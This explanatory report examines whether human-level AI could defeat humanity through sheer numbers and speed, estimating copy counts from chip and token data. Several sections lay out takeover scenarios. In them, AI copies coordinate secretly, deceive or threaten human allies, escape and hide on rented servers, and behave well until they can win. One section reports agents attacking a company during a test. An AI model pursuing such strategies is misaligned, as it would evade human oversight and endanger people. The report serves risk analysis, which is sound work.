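# Could roughly human-level AI overpower humanity through numbers and speed?

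## What does the question mean?

In writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), the system that defeats humanity is usually a superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems about as able as a skilled person might be enough if very many of them ran at once, worked quickly and acted together. Much of the argument depends on facts, such as how many copies the world's computers could run and how much thinking alone helps in a fight. But people debating those facts may mean different things by "human-level" or "defeat", so these terms need to be defined first.

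### Human level

Human-level AI, in this argument, is an AI that can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely at a computer can do, without being far better across the board. Such an AI could write software, run an advertising campaign, negotiate a contract by email or hire someone to move a crate, but it could not move the crate itself. The remote-worker test is practical because anyone who has worked for a year with a colleague they never met has a fair idea of what it covers.

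In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) objects to the notion of a human level. People differ enormously in how well they do any kind of mental work, so there is no single level to reach, and an AI that matched people at many things would surely be far ahead at some and well behind at others. His highest category below superintelligence is "full" artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. As he says, no human can do that, and it is more like the combined ability of a large body of experts.

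How surprising the conclusion is depends on the definition of "human-level". It is not very surprising that a million copies could be dangerous if each one is equivalent to a committee of the world's best experts. If each is a competent remote worker, the argument depends on their numbers and speed. Karnofsky's definition shifts somewhat. He begins with a system of broadly human ability, but later in the Cold Takes essay he supposes that each copy might have skills that are still human but far from typical, like those of an unusually highly paid scientist, software engineer or trader.

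It is unclear whether today's systems count as roughly human-level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026) reported that leading systems had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal standard, yet still struggled to count the objects in a picture. They could reliably finish some half-hour programming jobs but not projects lasting days. The report's evidence stops in December 2025, and it found that the length of software task AI could manage had been doubling about every seven months, so the half-hour figure may already be out of date.

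### Trained once, run many times

Nearly all current general-purpose AI uses neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions or trillions of them. Training means finding good values for these weights. The developer feeds the network an immense number of examples, and whenever the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next output a little better. According to Bengio and colleagues, the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

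Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has copied the model. Whoever holds the weights can load them onto suitable chips and run the model, which engineers call inference. One running session is an instance, or copy. Many instances can run at the same time from the same weights, and none has access to what the others are doing unless something passes messages between them. An agent is an instance that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a memory store or the ability to run programs. AI differs most plainly from a human workforce in that adding another instance takes only more chips, whereas a second surgeon takes as many years to train as the first.

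This report often uses two units, tokens and FLOP. Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of a word. According to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, engineers used to consider a model fast enough if it produced 10 tokens a second, which they took as the speed of human reading. A FLOP ("floating-point operation") is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and FLOP/s means operations per second.

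Karnofsky compares AI to Windows, which Microsoft spent a fortune to develop but which each user spends very little to run. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, each weight used to produce a token requires one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N active weights needs about 2N FLOP per token, plus some further operations for relating the words of a text to one another. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, a token takes about three times as much computing in training as in use, or about 6N FLOP, and modern models train on something like 10 trillion tokens. Training a model therefore takes about as much computing as producing 30 trillion tokens with it. Aguirre estimates that about 7 tokens a second matches the pace of human thought. An instance running continuously at that rate would produce about 220 million tokens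 a year.

Training ÷ running one instance for a year ≈ (6N × 10¹³) ÷ (2N × 2.2 × 10⁸) ≈ 140,000

The amount of computation used to train the model would be enough to run about 140,000 instances of it for a year at roughly the speed of human thought. The model's size, N, cancels out of the calculation, so the result does not depend on it.

Aguirre's direct estimates give a much smaller ratio. He puts training at 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and running at human speed at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which works out to only about thirty to three thousand instance-years. He calls the running figure very rough, and it looks too high. It starts from 560 trillion FLOP per token for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. At two operations per weight, that would require 280 trillion active weights, but Aguirre describes such models as having up to trillions. The larger ratio is probably the better guide, at least for a model that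 simply writes out its answer.

Each copy of an AI takes little computing to run, but developers with many customers run many copies, so the total is large. In 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. Epoch AI worked out that doing this for a year would take about as much computing as OpenAI used for training that year.

The number of copies could be much smaller for newer "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and do better on hard problems when they use more computing to do so. Aguirre estimates that o3, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each question of a puzzle test that competent people answer in 10 to 100 seconds. Keeping pace with a person would therefore take around 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute would run a single copy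 for less than two weeks. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), makes the general point that if ability depends on heavy computing at the time of use, each copy costs more, fewer can run at once, and the first human-level systems may be very expensive.

A human-level AI that is expensive to run at first might not stay expensive for long. For many tasks, a developer can get the same performance by spending more on training and less on each use. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* starts from this tradeoff. Still, some time could pass between the arrival of the first human-level AI and the arrival of a vast number of them.

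### Faster, more numerous or better

Most of the vocabulary for intelligence above human level comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. Chapter 3 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) divided the idea into three forms: speed superintelligence, collective superintelligence and quality superintelligence. The EA Forum, an online discussion site, has a short entry on each form that records his definition.

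A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example, quoted on organism.earth, is a software copy of a brain that runs ten thousand times as fast as the original and could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. It improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, somewhat as humans are more intelligent than other animals. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's 2014 summary of the chapter for a reading group, compares the three types to a baker who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

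The question concerns AI whose advantage over people lies in speed and numbers rather than quality of thought. A clever person, given time, could have had any idea that a single copy has. But there are a great many copies, and they may work quickly.

Speed and numbers are not interchangeable, though. Grace points out that a group can only help with work that divides into parts, that its members lose time communicating, and that adding members doesn't make any one of them faster. A person running at ten times normal speed would find a single fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching side by side would finish only a little sooner than one. She concludes that a fast mind can do nearly anything a comparable group can, except perhaps supply the variety of knowledge that different people bring. She also observes that existing large collective intelligences, such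 as companies, governments and academic fields, move slowly compared with the people in them.

Bostrom argues that the three forms of superintelligence are directly good at different things, but that any of them could eventually build the others. This makes the restriction to speed and numbers harder to maintain. A large enough population of human-level copies could work on AI research and produce qualitatively smarter AI. If that happened before any conflict, humanity would face a superintelligence of the familiar kind, and the copies' numbers would have mattered only as a means of creating it. The narrower claim is that the copies could win without first building a smarter system.

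If a hundred million fast, well-organised, human-level copies could defeat the rest of the world, they would very likely count, taken together, as a collective superintelligence on Bostrom's 2014 definition. Two people could therefore agree on every detail of what would happen and still disagree about whether "merely human-level" AI had done it. Aguirre's baseline picture of superintelligence is similarly a large number of AGIs running at a hundred times human speed with excellent coordination, although he also makes each of them much more capable than the top human expert.

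Part of the dispute is therefore about words, but where the power comes from still matters in practice. If it comes from insight that no human could match, people may be unable to foresee what they would face, and they will not learn much from counting chips. If it comes from quantity, the danger depends on chips, electricity, the speed of each copy and the channels through which copies communicate, all of which people can measure and to some extent control. A large group of copies would also have the weaknesses of large organisations. Bostrom remarks that nothing in the definition of collective superintelligence implies that a more collectively intelligent society is wiser.

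### Winning, and wanting to

Overpowering humanity means killing, subjugating or containing people, or permanently taking control from them, despite their resistance. Karnofsky also means a literal defeat, with people "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", and he explicitly excludes subtler harms such as manipulation that leaves people less well informed. This standard is stricter than what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A few thousand stolen copies of an AI that hid on rented computers and could never be removed might meet that description without ruling anyone. If people slowly hand their decisions to AI because it is convenient, that may be a serious loss, but it doesn't count as overpowering because nobody resisted.

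The question is whether AI could win such a contest, not whether it would start one. Bengio and colleagues separate three conditions for a loss of control: the AI must have sufficient capabilities, it must have a propensity to use them harmfully, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The argument from numbers and speed is about capability and takes propensity as given. Karnofsky, for example, asks his readers to imagine that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and to consider only what happens next. Opportunity also affects the answer, because a population of copies with access to bank accounts, cloud computing and factory controls starts from a much stronger position than one confined to answering customers' questions.

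Karnofsky thinks the capability alone should worry people, because very few things could end civilisation if they tried and it seems unwise to build another. Others would reply that a capability nobody uses does no harm. According to Bengio and colleagues, experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is because they differ on AI's future abilities, its propensities and how it will be deployed. Knowing whether AI could win is therefore not enough to estimate the chance of a takeover, although a firm no would remove much of the reason to worry about one.

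The assumption about motive also requires the copies to share an aim, so that they side with one another against people. Some might instead keep working for their owners or pursue purposes of their own. If a hundred million copies each had a different aim, people could try to divide them, as they have long done with crowds. Even copies with a shared aim might be unable to find each other, agree on a plan and keep it secret while people were watching, but that is a question of ability rather than motive.

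## How does the argument run, and who has made it?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* credits its AI with "cognitive superpowers", such as redesigning itself into something smarter, or planning so well that nobody sees the attack coming. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay does without them. He doesn't number his steps, but they amount to these:

1. Somebody builds a human-level AI.
2. Its developer can run a vast number of copies.
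3. The copies earn money and do research, and both lead to more copies.
4. The copies coordinate with one another against people.
5. They secure hardware that people cannot switch off.
6. A population of copies that rivals humanity in numbers and resources can then defeat it.

### From one system to a rival population

Karnofsky supposes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, which he considered fairly soon when he wrote. He relies on a report by Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, for how much computing power such a system would need. He works out that the computing power used to train the system could also run "several hundred million copies" for about a year each. That is roughly two thousand times the 140,000 copies estimated from current models, because he assumed a far larger training run.

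Several hundred million copies would be over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and over a hundred times the American armed forces with their reserves. But they would be only 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, so they would have to multiply before they rivalled humanity. Karnofsky expects them to do this by earning as much as well-paid professionals and buying more hardware, and by researching ways to run more copies on the hardware they have. He thinks their population could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one. He doesn't estimate how quickly, and he admits it is hard to say how fast they could develop technology or make money in markets.

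Karnofsky gives much less attention to coordination. In a footnote, he suggests that the copies could communicate by opening email accounts and writing to one another. But he assumes a great deal here, because the AIs he has in mind include those that people would be relying on for their own defence. If companies and governments each had loyal AI systems, the total number of copies in the world would be a poor predictor of who would win.

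The copies also need servers to run on, and people could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of them. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AI, but he expects a large population of skilled copies to find a way around it. He thinks the argument then needs little more, because something with human-like skills, a hostile purpose and a population comparable to humanity's is a "civilization-level problem".

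Karnofsky supports this last step with a comparison. Suppose another planet held a huge, fast-growing population of highly skilled humans, comparable in size to Earth's, who were trying to bring down civilisation using only the Internet. He thinks this would worry us, and that a large population of AIs without bodies should worry us for the same reason. The comparison is a good response to the feeling that software can't hurt anyone, because the people on the other planet couldn't touch anything here either, yet they could trade, hire, persuade and operate machines from a distance.

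The comparison overstates the AI's advantage in one way. Nobody on Earth can cut off another planet's electricity, but the copies would run in buildings that people own, on power that people supply, so the AI would still have to obtain secure hardware. The comparison may understate the danger in another way, since we would presumably be suspicious of messages from a hostile planet, while companies would be giving the copies work and the passwords needed to do it.

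### Two scenarios

In an appendix he calls "necessarily speculative", Karnofsky describes two ways events might go. In the first, people do most of the work of making AI numerous and powerful because doing so is profitable. The company that builds the first human-level system runs huge numbers of copies to do research and make money. Other organisations adopt the technology, and in time AI takes part in high-level business decisions and perhaps operates vehicles, robots and military aircraft.

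The copies in this scenario are hostile but mostly behave well, since good behaviour leads people to make more of them. A few get caught misbehaving, but this doesn't persuade the world to give up AI. Karnofsky compares the copies to a population on the verge of revolution, which doesn't attack its government until it sees a real chance of winning. He would expect some warning signs, as before civil wars, but doubts that people would act on them in time.

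At some point the copies need what he calls an "AI headquarters". Human allies who had been deceived, threatened or promised good treatment later might hold the property in their own names. Or the copies might keep using a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work. The headquarters then grows until it has enough allies and destructive power that governments hesitate to attack it, as they do with many fairly small countries today. Governments might see that something was wrong without knowing how large the threat was. When the headquarters attacks, AIs elsewhere join it. People can shut down the ones they catch, but they then lose the use of the servers and robots those AIs were running, and fall further behind.

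In the second scenario, people move cautiously and allow human-level AI only a tiny share of the world's computing power. Karnofsky thinks this might be more dangerous in many ways. Anyone who could buy or rent a lot of hardware could create a large number of AIs, a situation that the researcher Carl Shulman describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One system might escape, make a few copies of itself, find some human allies and earn money to pay for more copies. To outsiders, the operation might look like an ordinary finance firm renting servers.

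The two scenarios depend on different premises. In the first, the AI has numbers and access from the beginning, but copies working for many different owners have to take the same side. In the second, every copy descends from a single system, which makes a common purpose easier to imagine, but the system starts with almost nothing and has to grow unnoticed. A world that kept AI to a tiny share of its computing power would need some way to enforce the limit, probably by monitoring who uses large numbers of chips, and this would also make it harder for the escaped system in the second scenario to expand. Karnofsky relies on poor computer security, which helps explain how a system might escape but not how it could grow unnoticed in such a world.

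### Could anyone use so many workers?

Hundreds of millions of AI copies would be hard to put to work within a year. A firm that took on a million people at once would have to decide what each of them did, in what order, and who answered to whom. Such coordination is harder for office work than for a million drones all watching the same city. Turning research into money also takes time. A new drug has often needed 10 to 15 years to reach the market, because somebody must make it, test it on patients and get a regulator's approval. The first developer might have only six months to two years before its rivals had human-level AI too. In that time, the copies could do brilliant research and still not earn enough to buy many more chips.

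There are partial answers. Some research divides into pieces that need little management, and copies might manage other copies. Organisations would probably have had years of practice with weaker systems. Investors might also lend against promising inventions long before any were on sale. Even so, the AI population could grow more slowly than Karnofsky suggests, and for a while its growth would depend on human managers, investors and customers.

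Competition between countries might change what the copies worked on. At 2021 prices, a training run as large as the one Karnofsky assumed would have cost about $10 trillion, around a tenth of the world's annual output. Computing gets cheaper, but a project on anything like this scale would probably involve a government. A government racing a rival might care more about weapons, surveillance and raw materials than about profitable inventions. It might also keep the AI in a fortified site with its own power supply, to protect it from missiles and spies. The copies would then already have a headquarters, built by people, and would not need to acquire one.

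So a takeover doesn't seem to require hundreds of millions of copies. But a much smaller population would need something to make up for its numbers, such as weapons, a protected site or powerful human allies. Anyone who assumes fewer copies therefore has to explain more about how the AI would get these.

### Other versions of the argument

In his essay, Karnofsky assumes the AI is hostile. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, a 2022 article on the same blog, Cotra tries to explain where that hostility might come from. She considers the most straightforward way to build a very capable AI, which is to train one large neural network on a wide variety of tasks, from software development to writing novels, and use human judgements of its work to improve it. In her scenario, the developers take the obvious safety precautions if they don't cost much or cause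 long delays. She worries that the AI will learn to do whatever earns its supervisors' approval, which can differ from what they actually want. As the AI becomes more capable and understands that it is in training, its good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of what it would do with more freedom.

Cotra's account also helps explain how the copies could coordinate. If every copy comes from the same training, a flaw in the AI's aims is likely to be present in all of them. They still might not cooperate, since two copies could each want something for themselves. But the argument doesn't require millions of independently built systems to all turn against people by coincidence. Karnofsky made his own case for the motive in a later Cold Takes post, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, where he argued that disaster was likely by default if present methods led directly to powerful enough AI.

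Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, had discussed groups of copies in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), using the term "collective AGI" for a large group of AGIs working together. Copies of a simple AI can only do more of the same task, whereas AGIs could split a difficult problem into parts and share them out. The group could therefore manage work too complex for any one member. Karnofsky mostly compares populations and resources, but on Ngo's account it also matters how well the copies divide up their work, because a badly organised group might achieve little more than its members could separately.

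Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes speed prominent in his version of the argument. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, describes an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do and is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The computing power used to train it could run millions of copies, which he says matches the size of the clusters projected for about 2027. Each copy would absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though it might have to wait for slower software or for events in the physical world. The copies could work separately or together, with some groups trained for particular jobs.

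Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks how a national security adviser would assess a country of 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thinks it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. The strongest objection he sees is that the geniuses have no bodies. He replies that they could take over existing robots or help develop new ones, and that people already do a lot for others they have never met.

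If the work divides up easily, a few million copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed could do as much thinking as tens or hundreds of millions running at human speed, so Amodei's total is not far from Karnofsky's. The speed figure is imprecise, however, since one sentence in the essay describes AI as operating hundreds of times faster than humans but taking only ten cognitive actions for each of ours.

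More seriously, his conclusion doesn't support the narrower claim about human-level AI, because every member of his country is cleverer than the cleverest people. He doesn't say what would happen if they were merely competent, or go through the steps of a takeover. He regards the country's ability to win as clear and concentrates on whether it would want to. He rejects the view that hostility follows inevitably, or even probably, from first principles.

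### A warning about the internet

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. By September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had a more immediate worry, that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected the scale to keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. His company, Anthropic, sells the kind of technology he is warning about, and he acknowledges that its critics accuse it of hype.

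The warning is relevant to the middle of Karnofsky's argument because a persistent botnet would show that a group of AI agents could act together and keep hold of machines that people were trying to take back. It was not a prediction that AI would defeat humanity within a year. Damage of that size would be less than one per cent of the world's annual output, and people whose computers belong to a botnet are not dead or imprisoned.

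Some specialists think even this is unlikely. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News for *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the variety of equipment and operating systems on the internet helps protect it, since there is "no central switch to flip". In the same report, John Thickstun of Cornell University said that a takeover would need enormous computing power, and that advanced chips are scarce and subject to export controls. He thought the agents would need human help to get many more chips.

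Misra's objection is a good one against seizing the whole internet, but Karnofsky's copies need only enough hardware to survive and grow. Thickstun's point counts for more against them, because an AI that hijacked a million household devices would have plenty of reach but might have nowhere to run a large model. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, Aguirre suggested that an AI could get around this by running on a cloud provider's chips, either paying for them itself or relying on a customer who didn't know it was there. The developer couldn't then turn it off. How far the copies could multiply depends partly on how much computing an AI could get this way before somebody noticed.

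### Facts and assumptions

The argument starts from two assumptions, that a human-level AI exists and that its copies want to combine against people. Forecasters can argue about when the first will come true, and Cotra gives reasons for expecting the second.

The number of copies is an empirical question and probably the easiest to estimate. Whether the copies could multiply through their own earnings and research is also empirical. It depends on how reliably they work and how quickly the rest of the economy can use what they produce, so evidence from today's companies will only partly answer it.

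Karnofsky assumes the copies are willing to coordinate, but researchers can test how well AI agents coordinate. Security tests and real break-ins can also show how easily AI gets hold of hardware. They provide less evidence about whether it could keep that hardware once governments were determined to take it back.

The claim that a rival population would win is also factual, but nobody can test it directly. Karnofsky supports it mainly with the comparison to another planet and his own judgement, so most of the evidence has to come from history, economics and military experience. His conclusion could still hold with far fewer copies if they controlled enough weapons or had enough human help.

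## How many copies could run on the computing power that exists?

Published estimates range from about 100,000 human-level AI workers on one company's chips to billions on the world's. Each is calculated by dividing an amount of computing power by the amount one worker would need. Most of the disagreement is about how much one worker would need, since nobody has a human-level AI to measure.

Estimates also use different units. Karnofsky counts copies that run day and night. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, counts digital workers, each defined as the amount of AI output that equals one person's working day. A copy that thinks at human speed but never stops does three eight-hour days of work every 24 hours, so 300 million such copies would be about 900 million digital workers.

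### Starting from the training budget

In a footnote to his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky assumes that a human-level AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run.

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

This is a total amount of work, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how fast the developer's chips are. Chips that took a year to do the training could run about 300 million copies at a time, and chips that took only four months could run about three times as many.

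Karnofsky adapted both figures from Cotra's report. He assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in her central estimate, and that training uses about ten times the computing power she thought would be available in 2036. With her figure for running and his for training, the answer falls to 30 million years. He says that using her central assumptions throughout would give a larger answer than his, presumably because they put the computing power needed for training even higher.

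Nobody has this much computing power today. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at the end of 2025. Each H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Even at full speed, that much hardware would need about nine years to perform 10³⁰ operations.

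At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each, OpenAI's chips could run about 34 million of Karnofsky's copies if they worked at their rated maximum. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and Epoch AI assumes that they reach only 5 to 30 per cent of the maximum when running a language model. That leaves roughly 2 to 10 million copies. The figure of "several hundred million" depends on a training run far beyond current hardware, but Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power each copy needs still gives millions of copies on the chips that one company already uses.

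### Starting from the brain

Another approach is to assume that an AI needs as many operations a second as a human brain. In October 2025, Epoch AI did this calculation for OpenAI, mainly for comparison with a method Epoch preferred. It estimated that the chips OpenAI used to run models, rather than train them, could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, and it assumed that matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

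10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 100,000

OpenAI would therefore have had enough computing power for about 100,000 brains. But Epoch AI acknowledges that it's very hard to say how many operations a brain does. Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per brain would raise the total to a million.

Human-level AI may also not need as much computing power as the brain. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, used between 100 and 600 billion FLOP for each token. At the pace of human thought, about eight tokens a second, that is between 1 and 5 trillion FLOP/s, at least 200 times less than the figure for the brain. If human-level AI turns out to be about the size of GPT-5, the estimate of 100,000 copies is much too low. If it needs a model hundreds of times larger, or hundreds of times as many tokens, the estimate may be about right.

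### Counting tokens

Epoch AI's preferred method compares the number of tokens that OpenAI's models produce in a day with the number that a person gets through in a day's work, so it doesn't rely on estimates about the brain.

Epoch AI estimated the first number in two ways. One estimate divided the hardware's 10²⁵ FLOP a day by 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The other was based on usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each is 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for businesses that connect their own software to the model brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a middle estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

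Epoch AI assumed that a person thinks at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 180,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, over eight hours.

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million digital workers

But this calculation holds only if a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought. Epoch AI checked this using tests by METR, an organisation that gives AI systems software tasks and measures how long skilled people need for the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour working day would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would support only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

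Epoch AI combined these into an estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The METR figures seem the better guide for most purposes because they measure tokens per finished piece of work. Epoch AI didn't rely on them alone because GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens for some tasks, such as translation, than a person's thinking time would suggest. The estimate applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and many jobs include tasks that it couldn't do with any amount of computing.

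*Compute as People*, by the pseudonymous blogger caseymilkweed, also uses METR's results but works from prices. In METR's tests, about $80 of AI use did about 13 hours of human work. That is roughly $6 per hour of work, half the hourly cost of renting an H100, so one H100 can do the work of two experts. At the end of 2024, the world had Nvidia chips equivalent to about 4 million H100s, enough to do the work of 8 million experts at once, equal to about 1 per cent of the number of knowledge workers in the world.

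At that rate, the 480,000 H100s that Epoch AI thought OpenAI was using to run models would support about a million copies at a time. Working around the clock, they would amount to roughly 3 million digital workers, near the low end of Epoch AI's range from METR's tasks. The agreement is some reassurance about the arithmetic, but it isn't independent evidence because both calculations depend on software tasks from METR.

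### What the world's chips could write in a day

If AI could spread to other people's chips, it may be wrong to count only a single company's. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the combined output of the world's Blackwell chips, a recent generation from Nvidia. About 3.4 million of them existed by the end of 2025, making up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch assumed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, and that each user got at least 35 tokens a second.

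The result depends on how language models use memory. The chips first process all the text in a request together. They then write the answer one token at a time, and at each step they read the model's weights from memory, which for Kimi K2.6 means moving about 500 gigabytes. Doing that for one user would be very wasteful, so engineers serve hundreds at once and use each reading of the weights to give every user a token.

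Users can't share a KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each token the model has already processed so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The chips must read each user's cache separately. Long texts also take more computing, because the model relates every token to the ones before it. Adding users increases the output of a 72-chip rack up to about 870 users with 8,000 tokens of input, but only up to about 130 users with 25,000 tokens.

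Epoch AI scaled down its theoretical figures to fit 111 real runs of a closely related model. It estimated that, with 1,000 tokens of output per request, the Blackwell chips could together generate 20 billion tokens a second for inputs of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for inputs of 25,000, and 500 million for inputs of 128,000.

These rates can be turned into workers with the tokens per working day from Epoch AI's earlier estimate. At the highest rate:

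20 billion tokens a second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 quadrillion tokens a day

1.7 quadrillion ÷ 8 million ≈ 200 million workers

1.7 quadrillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 7 billion workers

The same calculation for all three lengths of input gives the following numbers of digital workers.

| Input per request | 240,000 tokens per working day | 800,000 tokens per working day | 8 million tokens per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
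| 8,000 tokens | 7 billion | 2 billion | 200 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 2 billion | 650 million | 65 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 180 million | 54 million | 5 million |

The chips are the same in every cell, but going from short inputs to long ones divides the number of workers by 40, and going from the fewest tokens per working day to the most divides it by another 33. Measuring the input lengths and daily token use of a few AI workers over a week would therefore improve the estimate of how many the world could run more than a better count of chips would.

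The 7 billion in the top left corner is the least believable figure. It assumes an AI that can do a day's work using no more tokens than a person thinks in that time, and that never needs to look at more than a few dozen pages at once. That might be true of answering customers' questions. An AI working on a long project probably belongs nearer the bottom right, because it has to keep its instructions, files and earlier steps in view and spends extra tokens on attempts that fail.

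But the bottom row is probably too pessimistic. Epoch AI treats each request as new, so the chips have to process all 128,000 tokens before writing 1,000. An agent in the middle of a task mostly rereads what it has already seen. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, the model has already processed more than 85 per cent of the tokens that agents use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Reusing the stored results takes much less computation than processing the text again, although they still take up scarce memory.

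Kimi K2.6 is also a stand-in, since it isn't human-level. On Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, it scored about as well as GPT-5 had the previous August and eight points below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per token as Kimi. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit, while Kimi sells for close to what it costs to run. If so, GPT-5.5 would need nearly four times as much computing per token, and a human-level model might need even more. However, the calculation leaves out 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which could run more copies, though much of it is in older chips that are worse at this kind of work.

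*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a rougher calculation on the personal blog 01.me, puts the worldwide total at only 6.8 million digital workers in early 2026. It assumes 6 million chips, with 60 per cent of them running models, and 100 tokens a second for each worker. Those assumptions imply a total output of about 680 million tokens a second, close to Epoch AI's figure for long inputs. The estimate is low partly because it counts only workers active at the same moment, with no night shift.

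The world's existing chips could plausibly support tens of millions of digital workers, and perhaps a few hundred million, if a human-level model needed about as much computing power to run as today's best models. The newest published estimate is similar, although it includes chips that factories haven't made yet. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), an article for Epoch AI, uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, because a shortage of that memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make. Li and Bye estimate that the computing power produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running on the most capable models. They warn that delays in building data centres could keep some of the chips idle.

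### Who has the chips, and what else they are for

No single organisation could use all of this. By Epoch AI's middle estimates, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing power isn't used by the top developers.

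Developers also need chips for other things. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing power for research and training and the other half to serve customers. If it had stopped both at the end of the year, cutting off its billion or so users, and run GPT-5 workers on all its chips, it would have had about 3.6 times as many chips for them as in Epoch AI's October estimate. By the same method, that would have been enough for about 25 million digital workers.

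Customer demand is growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens the world could produce with a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the available signs of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processes, have been growing about tenfold. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million tokens of output per employee per day. By METR's measure, a digital worker needs about that many, so a firm like Meta may already be using roughly one digital worker per employee. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The world's Blackwell chips couldn't meet that demand with the longest inputs.

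A chip shortage would make each copy more expensive, and companies running human-level AI would have to compete for chips with people making videos and writing emails. The companies would probably win, because a company whose AI could do almost any remote job could earn more from a rented chip than most other customers. It could keep outbidding them until it ran short of money or profitable work. If two such companies bid against each other, the chips would run human-level AI whichever one won. Competing uses are therefore more likely to keep the population small in the first months than permanently.

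At 3.4 times a year, the number of copies the world's chips could run would grow tenfold in just under two years. Recent growth has been faster for the long tasks that agents do. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the total capacity of AI chips for these tasks grew 4.6-fold, while the number of operations they could do grew only 2.6-fold. Capacity grew faster because newer chips have more and faster memory and better connections to one another.

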